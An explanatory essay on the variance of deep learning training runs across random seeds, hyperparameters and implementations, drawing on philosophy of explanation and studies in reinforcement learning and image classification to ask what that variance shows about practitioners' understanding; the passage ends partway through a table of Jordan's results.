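# What Sensitivity to Random Seeds and Hyperparameters Shows About How Well Practitioners Understand Training

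## Training runs, and what understanding one requires

Deep learning fits large neural networks to data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Practitioners choose a training procedure, run it, and take whatever weights it produces. The results can shift when they change only the random seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator, when they put more effort into choosing the procedure's settings, called hyperparameters, or when one line of code differs. Some researchers take these shifts as a sign that practitioners do not understand how their own procedures work. How well practitioners understand training has become somewhat more important in practice since AI agents began to design training procedures, because judging the agents' understanding requires a human baseline.

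Whether the inference holds depends partly on what happens during training and partly on what it means to understand it.

### How a training run works

A *training run* is one execution of a training procedure from start to finished model. Take a language model, a network that receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The run usually begins with random weights. At each step the program draws a small batch of text from the training data, computes the model's predictions and scores them with a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. It then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight w with gradient g,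 the simplest version of this gradient step is

new w = w − η × g

where η is the *learning rate*. For a sense of scale, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained small Transformers (the network design behind most language models) on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens per run.

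A model with one weight shows why the learning rate, η, matters so much. Suppose the weight w starts at 1 and the loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. The gradient is w, so each step multiplies the weight by (1 − η). With η = 0.1, the weight shrinks by a tenth per step and gradually approaches zero. With η = 1, it reaches zero in one step. With η = 1.9, it overshoots zero every time but lands a little closer, so it still converges. With η = 2.1, each overshoot is 10% larger than the last, and after 50 steps the weight is more than a hundred times its starting size. Practitioners say that such a run *diverges*. The threshold here is η = 2, and for a steeper loss, ½aw² with a > 1, it is 2/a. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the steepness changes during training, so practitioners can't use this algebra to find the threshold in advance.

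Practitioners score the model on data it did not train on. They compare settings on a *validation set* during development and keep a *test set* for the final measurement, since picking the best of many settings on one set of data makes the score on that set too optimistic. A common score for language models is *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Wortsman and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,101 and a loss of about 10.4. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 2.9 to about 18.

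Two variations on this scheme are common. In *fine-tuning*, practitioners start from the weights of an earlier, larger run and continue training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as sorting reviews into favorable and unfavorable. They often add a new output layer with random weights, so the result still depends on chance even though most of the network has already been trained. *Reinforcement learning* does not require a fixed dataset. An *agent* acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a network, that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions. The environment returns a *reward*, a number that the policy is trained to increase over time. The agent learns from data that its own actions produce, so an accident early in the run can change everything that comes later.

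### What practitioners fix, and what they leave to chance

A *training recipe* is everything that determines a training run except its randomness: the data, architecture, algorithm, settings and code. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training, unlike a weight, which training adjusts. Even a simple recipe has more than a dozen hyperparameters. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, they include the learning rate, the length of the warm-up (5,000 steps) during which the learning rate rises to its peak, the batch size, a cap on the size of the gradient, the depth and width of the network, and the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

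The *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and the other random choices, which in reinforcement learning often include the actions that the agent tries out. Unlike a learning rate, a seed has no magnitude. Seed 2 is not more of anything than seed 1, and it makes no sense to ask which way the result would move if the seed went up. One can only ask how widely the results spread over many seeds. (Fixing the seed does not always make two runs identical either, because hardware and software can add small differences of their own.)

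An *implementation detail* is a choice that is present in a method's code but absent from its published description, or only a minor part of it. Weight decay is an example. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, who proposed AdamW, a widely used rule for turning gradients into steps, recommended shrinking the weights by a fraction that does not depend on the learning rate. The default code in the popular libraries PyTorch and Optax multiplies that fraction by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a setting of 0.1 in the default code shrinks the weights as much as a setting of 0.0001 in the recommended version. If the learning rate rises to 0.01, the default code shrinks them ten times as much, while the recommended version shrinks them by the same fraction as before. So if two teams both report using AdamW with weight decay, and both raise the learning rate tenfold, a team using the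 default code also increases its weight decay, while a team using the recommended version does not. Wortsman and colleagues found that the final loss depends less on the learning rate under the recommended version.

### Understanding as knowledge of what would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* gives an account of explanation that suits this subject well. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Woodward holds that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different under an intervention on its causes. If a knee knocks a table and an ink bottle falls over, the knock explains the spill because the bottle would have stayed upright without it. The explanation doesn't need to cite a law of nature. Similarly, when we explain a patient's recovery by a drug, we are saying something about what would have happened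 without the drug. Woodward calls the questions that such explanations answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change the value of E or its probability distribution. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C, roughly what a clean experiment achieves. Such a relationship usually holds over a limited range. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it breaks. Woodward calls a relationship *invariant* over the range of interventions under which it continues to hold.

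Philosophers have raised several objections to this account that concern interventions nobody could carry out. These objections matter little for training, because a practitioner can change almost any part of a recipe and run it again if there is enough compute.

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski argued in 2010 that people attribute understanding to someone based on that person's ability to answer what-if questions. In a later paper, *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, they conclude that understanding therefore comes in degrees. How much a person understands depends on how many correct what-if inferences the person can make and how precise they are, though some questions matter more than others. On this view, understanding a recipe consists of *counterfactual knowledge*, which is knowledge of how the result would have differed if something in the recipe had been different.

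The same authors distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, and experiments support the distinction. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes studies by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which people rated how well they understood devices and then explained in detail how the devices worked. They rated their original understanding again after writing the explanation, after answering an expert's diagnostic questions and after reading an expert's account, and the ratings dropped strongly. People judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately. This contrast seems relevant to training, because someone may be right that they can carry out a recipe but wrong that they know why it works. However, the participants were ordinary people, and Ylikoski presents the claim that scientists suffer from the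 same illusion as a hypothesis. He supports it with general considerations: scientists have the same minds as everyone else, journals rarely ask for explicit explanations, and researchers at the frontier have no established answers to check theirs against.

### Four grades of knowledge about one learning rate

Suppose a practitioner trains a language model with a learning rate of 0.003. The practitioner might know four things about that number, each requiring more understanding than the one before.

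The least a practitioner can know about a hyperparameter value is that it works. The value came from a colleague or a published recipe, and the model trains. Much engineering relies on knowledge like this. But it doesn't explain anything yet by the standard in Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), because an explanation has to be right about at least one case in which the outcome would have been different.

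The next question is the *direction* of the change, or whether a learning rate of 0.01 would give a higher or a lower loss. Even this can be hard to predict. In the toy case, the loss after a given number of steps falls as the learning rate goes from 0.1 to 1 and rises again beyond that. Someone who has learned that lower learning rates are safer is right that they help avoid divergence, but may be wrong about which setting gives the better model.

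Knowing the *amount* means being able to say how much higher or lower. Wortsman and colleagues got at this by training models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and plotting the final validation loss against the learning rate. They also boiled each curve down to one number, *learning rate sensitivity*:

sensitivity = average over η of [ min(loss at η, loss before training) − best loss in the range ]

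Suppose two runs end with losses of 3.0 and 3.1, and a third diverges and is assigned the untrained model's loss of 10.4. The gaps from the best run are 0, 0.1 and 7.4, so the sensitivity, their average, is 2.5. Nearly all of that comes from the failed run, so a difference between two such figures may be mostly due to a single failure.

The hardest thing to know is the range of models over which an answer holds. In the same experiments, the learning rate at which training diverges in the standard design gets lower as the models get bigger. A setting that works well on a small model can therefore fail on a large one, even if the practitioner has a perfect curve for the small model. The failure occurs when attention logits, the internal scores a network uses to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, grow too large. A modification called qk-layernorm, which rescales the quantities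 that go into those scores, let the team train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. The team also tracked how the scores grew with model size in the unmodified design and predicted from the trend that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, which they confirmed by training it.

A claim's range can grow by covering more cases or by including more variables, but only the second adds depth. Finding that 0.003 also works on ten other models widens the claim's scope, while finding how the point of failure depends on model size adds a variable to the relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two laws of physics. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases yields a statement that covers more systems than either law alone, but it explains nothing more about what the pressure of a gas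 depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that turning a background condition into a variable in the relationship is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

They also give an example about watering a plant, which applies almost directly to training. A simple formula may relate a plant's height to the total water and fertilizer it receives, and may hold reasonably well over some range, but it fails if the gardener pours out all the water on the last day of the season. The total is a real cause of the height, but it is too coarse a variable. A published learning rate is often too coarse in the same way. For Wortsman and colleagues, it means the peak of a schedule that rises during warm-up and then declines, and their larger models were stable at a peak of 0.3 only if the warm-up was long. The effect of setting the learning rate to 0.3 therefore depends on the warm-up.

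Practitioners do not have to acquire the grades of understanding in order. For example, a practitioner may know that large models tolerate lower learning rates than small ones, which is knowledge about range, but have only a vague idea of the amounts.

### The argument from sensitivity

With these pieces in place, the argument that practitioners do not understand training looks like this:

1. Understanding a training recipe means knowing what would change its results.
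2. The results of training change in ways that practitioners did not expect.
3. Therefore, practitioners' understanding of their recipes is shallow.

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, challenges the first premise as it stands, arguing that someone can have the what-if answers and still not understand. His example, borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis, is a letter of recommendation that causes someone's grandchildren to exist. The claim is true and answers a what-if question, but it is baffling until one hears that the letter led to a job, the job led to meeting a future partner, and so on. Adding the same number of other causal facts, such as who delivered the letter, does not help. Siegel concludes that understanding also requires grasping how the steps lead to the outcome, as in following a story. A similar case in training would be someone who has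 a huge table listing the loss for every learning rate and model size but no idea why large steps cause trouble.

This objection weakens the argument less than one might expect, because Siegel still holds that understanding requires counterfactual information, and the argument needs only that part of his view. If practitioners can't answer what-if questions, they lack understanding on his view too. His objection does cast doubt on inferring deep understanding from good predictions. Good results are even weaker evidence, since a practitioner with enough computing power can try many settings and keep the best one without having known beforehand how any of them would turn out.

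The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which treats two claims as one: that results change, which is about the system, and that practitioners did not expect the change, which is about people. The formula for learning rate sensitivity covers only the first, because it uses losses and learning rates and not what anyone believed. A recipe can be very sensitive to the learning rate even when everybody who uses it knows exactly where the good values lie. Wortsman and colleagues make a related point about μParam, a method of scaling a network's settings with its width. In their tests, it kept the best learning rate in the same place as models grew but did not reduce the sensitivity. They note that the sensitivity hardly matters in practice if the best value stays the same.

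People can also misunderstand a recipe when its results show no sensitivity. Suppose a team credits its success to a new component, but removing the component leaves the score unchanged. The team was wrong about what would happen. So sensitivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that people misunderstand a recipe. The argument needs evidence about what they expected, ideally a forecast they wrote down before the run.

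A failed training run is unwelcome, but it does not by itself show that the team misjudged the risk. Teams that trained large Transformers have reported instabilities that did not appear at smaller scale with the same hyperparameters. Presumably nobody pays for a large run that they expect to fail, but a team might have put the chance of failure at one in five and gone ahead anyway.

"Practitioners" could also mean a whole field or a single team. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard scientific understanding as something a community has through what its members can work out and do together. On that view, a field could know how the safe learning rate depends on model size even if a particular team in it did not, and evidence about the team would be weak evidence about the field.

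Nobody can predict the next throw of an ordinary die, but a person who knows dice can say that each face has a probability of one in six, that the long-run average is 3.5, and that the average of 100 throws will fall between about 3.2 and 3.8 some 95% of the time. The same person can also answer what-if questions exactly. For example, repainting the one as a seven would raise the long-run average to 4.5. Being unable to predict the next throw does not seem to make this understanding shallow. Woodward's condition for causation applies here because it covers causes that change only a probability distribution.

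Suppose a practitioner predicts that a classifier's accuracy will range from 88% to 92% across random seeds, and that halving the learning rate will lower the average by one point. If both predictions are correct, the practitioner understands those aspects of the recipe well, even without knowing what accuracy seed 7 will give. A practitioner who runs one seed, gets 92%, and expects 92% from the next has misjudged the odds, which is evidence of shallow understanding. A single surprising result is weaker evidence than it seems. The chance of rolling three sixes in a row is 1 in 216, so if thousands of people each roll a die three times, some will get three sixes even if nobody has misjudged the odds.

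The comparison with a fair die is limited, because anyone can work out the die's odds from its symmetry without throwing it. A training recipe has no such symmetry, so practitioners mostly learn its odds by running it repeatedly, which costs money. The die still shows that a person can understand a process without being able to predict its individual outcomes. Whether practitioners understand training in this way depends first on whether anyone has measured how much results vary between runs.

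## Measuring how far results move between runs

Seed variance is the spread of results that one recipe produces under different random seeds. To measure it, a practitioner runs the recipe many times, changing only the seed, and records each run's final score. This should come before any other experiment, because if repeats of an unchanged recipe differ by 500 points, a 200-point gain after changing the learning rate may be luck.

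The practitioner should then report the whole spread, using a plot of every score or a set of percentiles. Papers often give an average with its standard error instead, which shows how uncertain the average is. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average. With s = 400, the standard error falls from about 180 after 5 runs to 40 after 100, although the runs are just as scattered. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a misuse to report the uncertainty of an average as if it were variation between runs.

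Once practitioners know the spread, they can change one setting, keep everything else fixed and repeat the runs. Doing this for several settings shows which ones matter. But it measures each effect only at the default values of the other settings, so it can miss cases where two settings have to change together.

Much of the evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, because results tend to vary more between repeated runs there than in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples.

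### Two studies of simulated robots

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained policies for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that falls over easily. They used the algorithms TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, and DDPG, which learns from a stored pool of past experience. Their main score was the average return, where return is the total reward from one attempt at the task.

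The researchers varied seven settings one at a time, with five runs for each value. Some settings mattered a lot and others hardly at all. A policy network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller networks on HalfCheetah, but the choice of network made much less difference on Hopper. Changing a damping term in TRPO between 0.00001 and 0.1 had no significant effect.

Two earlier papers had reported that DDPG works best when all rewards are multiplied by 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no rescaling. Following the earlier advice therefore lowered returns, at least for this robot and this code. Some doubt remains because they ran each reward scale only five times and DDPG gave unstable results even after tuning.

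Published scores for the same baseline also differed. The paper that released the TRPO code reported an average return of 1914 on HalfCheetah after 500 iterations, while Islam and colleagues reached 3576 after the same number with settings they had tuned. A new method that scored 3000 would look much better or worse than TRPO depending on which figure it was compared with.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to four algorithms, again with five seeds per setting. One addition was PPO, a successor to TRPO that also limits each update. On Hopper, PPO scored 2790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The standard errors were 62 and 33, so the gap is nearly 40 times its own standard error, too large for seeds to explain. The original TRPO code scored higher with the larger network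 (2980) than with the smaller one (2674). PPO still scored 2704 when the team enlarged only its value network, which predicts future reward.

The paper offers a partial explanation. With the large network, each PPO update changed the policy's action probabilities far more. The KL divergence, the usual measure of that change, was on average 33.52 times as high as with the small network. PPO is supposed to keep these changes small, so the large network may have needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on each update. Somebody who knew this could have expected trouble, though perhaps not a score of 61. The result also shows how changing the network size may require changing another setting.

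Henderson and colleagues then compared three public implementations of TRPO, using the same hyperparameters for each. These are the average returns, with standard errors over five runs:

| TRPO implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the gap between 1939 and 205 is about six times its standard error, which is convincing even with five seeds. The gap between 834 and 205 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two lower-scoring implementations is better. On Hopper, the implementation that did worst on HalfCheetah has the highest average. The codebases differed in details such as the optimizer for the value network, so the name TRPO covered several methods with different scores on the same task.

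### Ten runs in two groups of five

In the best-known result from these papers, researchers trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test found a significant difference between them (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. Both groups came from the same distribution, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large when that is true.

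Both papers report this result with the same t and p to four decimal places, so they almost certainly describe the same ten runs and count as one piece of evidence. The earlier paper also reports that the two groups did not differ significantly on Hopper (p = 0.18).

How the researchers chose the split matters, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways. If a test has a false alarm rate of 5%, about six of those splits will come out significant on average, even though nothing distinguishes the groups. Islam and colleagues write that they formed the groups randomly, and that they wanted to find out whether it is *possible* to get significant differences this way. One example is enough to show that it is possible, but not how often it happens.

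The test's t of −9.09 and p-value of 0.0016 are, according to both papers, averages of t-tests along the entire training curve. This is why the two figures don't match. In a single t-test on ten final scores, a t of −9.09 would have given a p-value of about 0.00002. An average of many p-values does not have the usual meaning of a p-value.

Points along a curve are also far from independent, since a run that is ahead at iteration 3,000 is nearly always still ahead at iteration 3,001. A test that treats 100 such points per run as independent can make the standard error ten times too small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that mistakes of this kind can put confidence intervals off by more than a factor of ten. It recommends summarizing each independent run by one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

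With one number per run, the most lopsided of the 126 splits has a probability of 1/126, or about 0.008, which is the lowest p-value that comparing random splits can give. Getting a p-value of 0.0016 requires a further assumption, such as normally distributed scores or independent points.

A better check is to split the runs at random many times and count how often the test finds a difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) did this in *How Many Random Seeds?* with 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah. With groups of five, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, gave one about 10% of the time. The paper opens with one of these false alarms, a difference at p = 0.031 between two "famous" algorithms with five seeds each. It explains some pages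 later that both are the same DDPG code.

A proper test on five seeds per group raises false alarms only a little more often than it should. The more serious problem in 2017 was that many papers compared averages of five or fewer runs without any test. Henderson and colleagues note that some had picked the best few from a larger number of runs, and Islam and colleagues found that several codebases included a tool for finding the best seed.

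### How many seeds a comparison needs

Avoiding false alarms is only half the job, because a comparison with few seeds will also miss real differences. Suppose two methods have true average scores that differ by d, and single runs of each vary with standard deviation s. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that four experiments in five land beyond it. Solving for n gives

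n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 (s/d)²

Detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation therefore takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting one half that size takes 63. An exact calculation adds about one seed to each figure. By the same formula, a comparison with five seeds per method can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

Colas and colleagues work through an example with two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each averaged 3523 and 4905, with standard deviations of 1341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1), but with five seeds the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. They calculated that ten seeds would cut this to 19%, ran ten, and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037). The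 formula above gives 12 seeds because it assumes a two-sided test, while theirs was one-sided.

In practice, researchers don't know s in advance and have to estimate it, and small pilots underestimate it on average, sometimes by a lot. In one of their calculations, the correct number of seeds is 17, but an unlucky though ordinary pilot of five runs would lead a researcher to choose 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more seeds than the calculation gives. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, contains a real example of such an underestimate. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval was wider after 20 seeds than after 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

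The same arithmetic applies to language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training pretrained language models with reinforcement learning, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 5 percentage points. At that level, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Many published gains are around 2 points, but almost nobody runs enough seeds to confirm a gain that small.

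### Intervals instead of single scores

Researchers usually test reinforcement learning algorithms on a suite of tasks and summarize the results in one number, which adds another source of error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs. The team ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small random sets of those runs to see what a paper with few runs might have reported.

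The customary summary was the median across games of each game's average score. It varied so much between small sets of runs that a reliable comparison would take 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 of the usual rule of thumb. The median was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median from 5 runs differed from that for 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. At least one published ranking may have been reversed. Another put an algorithm called CURL above one called DER because CURL's evaluation used maximum scores. When the team evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

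Agarwal and colleagues knew that most groups could not afford 100 runs, so they looked for ways to report a handful honestly. They proposed three changes:

- Replace the single score with an interval. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there are, with replacement, and computes the summary score from the drawn runs. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval.
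- Replace the median with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. With 26 games and 5 runs, it averages 65 scores, whereas the median depends on at most two games. It needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.
- Plot a *performance profile*, a curve that gives the fraction of runs above each possible score.

They released a software library, rliable, that does all of this. They also rejected the simpler remedy of having everyone use the same fixed seeds. Fixed seeds make a result easier to repeat exactly, but they don't show whether the algorithm would do well with other seeds, and they may happen to favor one method.

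Five years later, Tanaka and Mahmood count the interval around the interquartile mean among the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field. They object that an interval around an average across many tasks gives little information about how much runs differ on any one task. The interquartile mean also discards the lowest quarter of scores, so if one run in five collapses on every game, it leaves out most of the collapsed runs. A reader could see them in the performance profile but not in the headline number.

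### How wide the spread is now

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) measured seed variance in supervised learning. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs, on image classification and on forecasting tasks such as road traffic and weather. They kept hardware and software fixed, so their figures reflect only the effect of the seed.

The spread depended heavily on when training stopped. For ResNet20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 100 accuracies averaged 75.94% after 10 passes through the data and spanned 11.04 points from worst to best. After 200 passes, they averaged 91.19% and spanned 1.18 points. Longer training did not always narrow the spread. For a forecasting model called Autoformer, the span tripled between the first pass and the tenth, and the average error got worse.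 Larger models did not consistently have a narrower spread either.

If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of 100 runs differ by about five standard deviations, so s is about 0.24 points for the fully trained ResNet20. The seed formula then gives about 4 seeds per method to confirm a half-point improvement and about 90 to confirm a tenth of a point. Whether three or five runs are enough in supervised learning therefore depends on the size of the claimed gain.

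However, Coakley and Gundersen rejected a bell shape for 71 of the 122 distributions they tested. The departures were mostly mild for image classifiers. Forecasting models had longer tails, averaging nearly three unusually bad runs per hundred, compared with one for image classifiers.

Results vary more between runs in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and only about 32% of the score distributions were consistent with a bell shape. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores, as a share of the possible range. On the 21 tasks they used to compare four algorithms, the spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four. In their supervised experiments, the spread never exceeded 5%.

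On a task where PPO has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed and most of the others did well. The average falls between the two groups, and a band of one standard deviation around it includes none of the failed runs. A team that ran five seeds would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

Fine-tuned language models can behave the same way. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples to detect made-up answers, and repeated the recipe with different seeds. Most runs scored about 0.97. About one in five fell short of the required level, and several of those did little better than chance, so here too the recipe almost never produces a model that scores near the average.

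Practitioners often don't report these measurements. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed model cards, the documents that accompany published models, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. In a random sample of 198 cards for fine-tuned language models, 56% listed the random seed, usually 42, but only three cards reported results from more than one training run. None stated how often training fails. Some research papers do better. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 22 analyzed variation across several training runs, while 38 did not discuss multiple runs.

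### What the spread says about the people

People can understand a recipe well even if its results vary widely, just as they can understand a die even though its rolls vary. The spread of ResNet20's accuracies across runs was about nine times as wide after 10 passes through the data as after 200, but this doesn't mean that people understood the longer training nine times as well.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, object to the word "instability" on similar grounds. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. Scores varied widely, in some cases even between games played by the same agent. They argue that "instability" implies errant and unexpected behavior, when this variation is normal for these algorithms. People go wrong when they expect the average score. For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the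 mean of about 2425 was among the rarest outcomes.

A narrow spread does not prove understanding either. PPO on Hopper had small standard errors with both policy networks, so a team that had only repeated the standard recipe would have seen steady scores around 2800. The team could not have learned from those runs that a larger network, of a size commonly used in other papers, would lower the score to 61.

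Researchers' claims are better evidence of what they understood. When Agarwal and colleagues reanalyzed results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On another benchmark, Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of outperforming the earlier algorithm on a randomly chosen task. If the researchers who made these claims believed them, they had misjudged what a new set of runs would show. But some may have known their evidence was weak and made the claims anyway, since a paper with a clear winner is easier to publish.

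For the same reason, a missing seed analysis is only weak evidence of ignorance. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so a researcher may know that five runs are too few but be unable to pay for more. Two of the model cards that Choi and colleagues read state that the released model was the best of three seeds, so their publishers had seen the variation but documented only the best run.

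The spread limits what a team can learn from its own experiments. If single runs vary by 5 points and the team uses five seeds per method, it can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The team may be right that a change to the recipe adds 2 points, but it can't have learned that from its own comparison.

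## Finding what the variation between runs consists of

When accuracy varies between runs of a recipe, some runs may have produced better models than others, or the models may be equally good and have missed different numbers of test questions by luck. Training several models and keeping the one with the highest test score helps only in the first case. In the second, that model will do no better than the others on new data.

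### Lucky seeds on two halves of a test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated these cases with far more runs than most researchers can afford. The recipe trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Jordan ran it 60,000 times at each of four lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data. (After 0 passes, the network still has its random starting weights.)

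After 64 passes, the accuracies averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Some seeds gave more than 95%, or over 10% fewer errors than average. A gain like this looks valuable because the two best methods on CIFAR-10 were less than a point apart for most of the benchmark's history.

To test whether the variation between runs was real, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. One half represented the data used to pick a seed, and the other represented new data. If a lucky seed produces a better model, the runs that do best on one half should also do best on the other.

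After 64 passes, the top quarter of runs on the selection half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, those runs were ahead by about 0.27 points on the selection half, so more than nine tenths of their lead was luck. The best run on the selection half was not above average on the other half.

### How much spread chance errors produce

Jordan also worked out how large the spread should be if all the trained models were equally good. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test image i wrong. Count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. One run's result on that image then has variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability εᵢ. A run's test error is the sum of its results on all n images, divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every pair, so

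variance of test error = (1/n²) × [ Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + Σ cov(i, j) ]

where the last sum goes over all ordered pairs of different images. The covariance of two images is positive if runs that miss one of them also tend to miss the other. If errors are independent across images, every covariance is zero, which leaves

variance of test error = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Suppose that every run gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and has an even chance on each of the remaining 1,000. Average accuracy is then 95%. The variance is 1,000 × 0.25 / 10,000², so the standard deviation is about 0.16 points, even though no run produces a better model than any other. If every run instead missed the same 500 images, the average would still be 95% but the spread would be zero. The spread therefore depends on how many images are borderline for the recipe, not only on average accuracy.

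For the 64-pass runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Pairs of test images also fit the assumption of independence. For one pair, 36.2% of the runs got one image right and 60.7% got the other right. Independence implies that 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs, only five departed from independence by 2 points or more.

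The small gap between 0.149 and 0.145 reveals how much the models really differ. A model that is better in general misses fewer images of every kind, which makes the covariances positive. Jordan proves that the average covariance between two randomly drawn images equals the variance of the true error rate, meaning the error rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. It follows that

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from independent errors)

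With the rounded figures, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, and the square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate from the unrounded figures is 0.033 points. Only about 5% of the observed variance came from real differences between models.

A team with an ordinary budget can't measure the 3% gap here, because a standard deviation estimated from 100 runs is uncertain by about 7%. But 100 runs are plenty to detect a recipe whose models differ a lot from one another.

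### Recipes whose models really differ

Jordan found several such recipes. The table compares some of them with steadier ones. The spreads are in percentage points, and the last column is the square of their ratio.

| Recipe and test data | Observed spread | Estimated true spread | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
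| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

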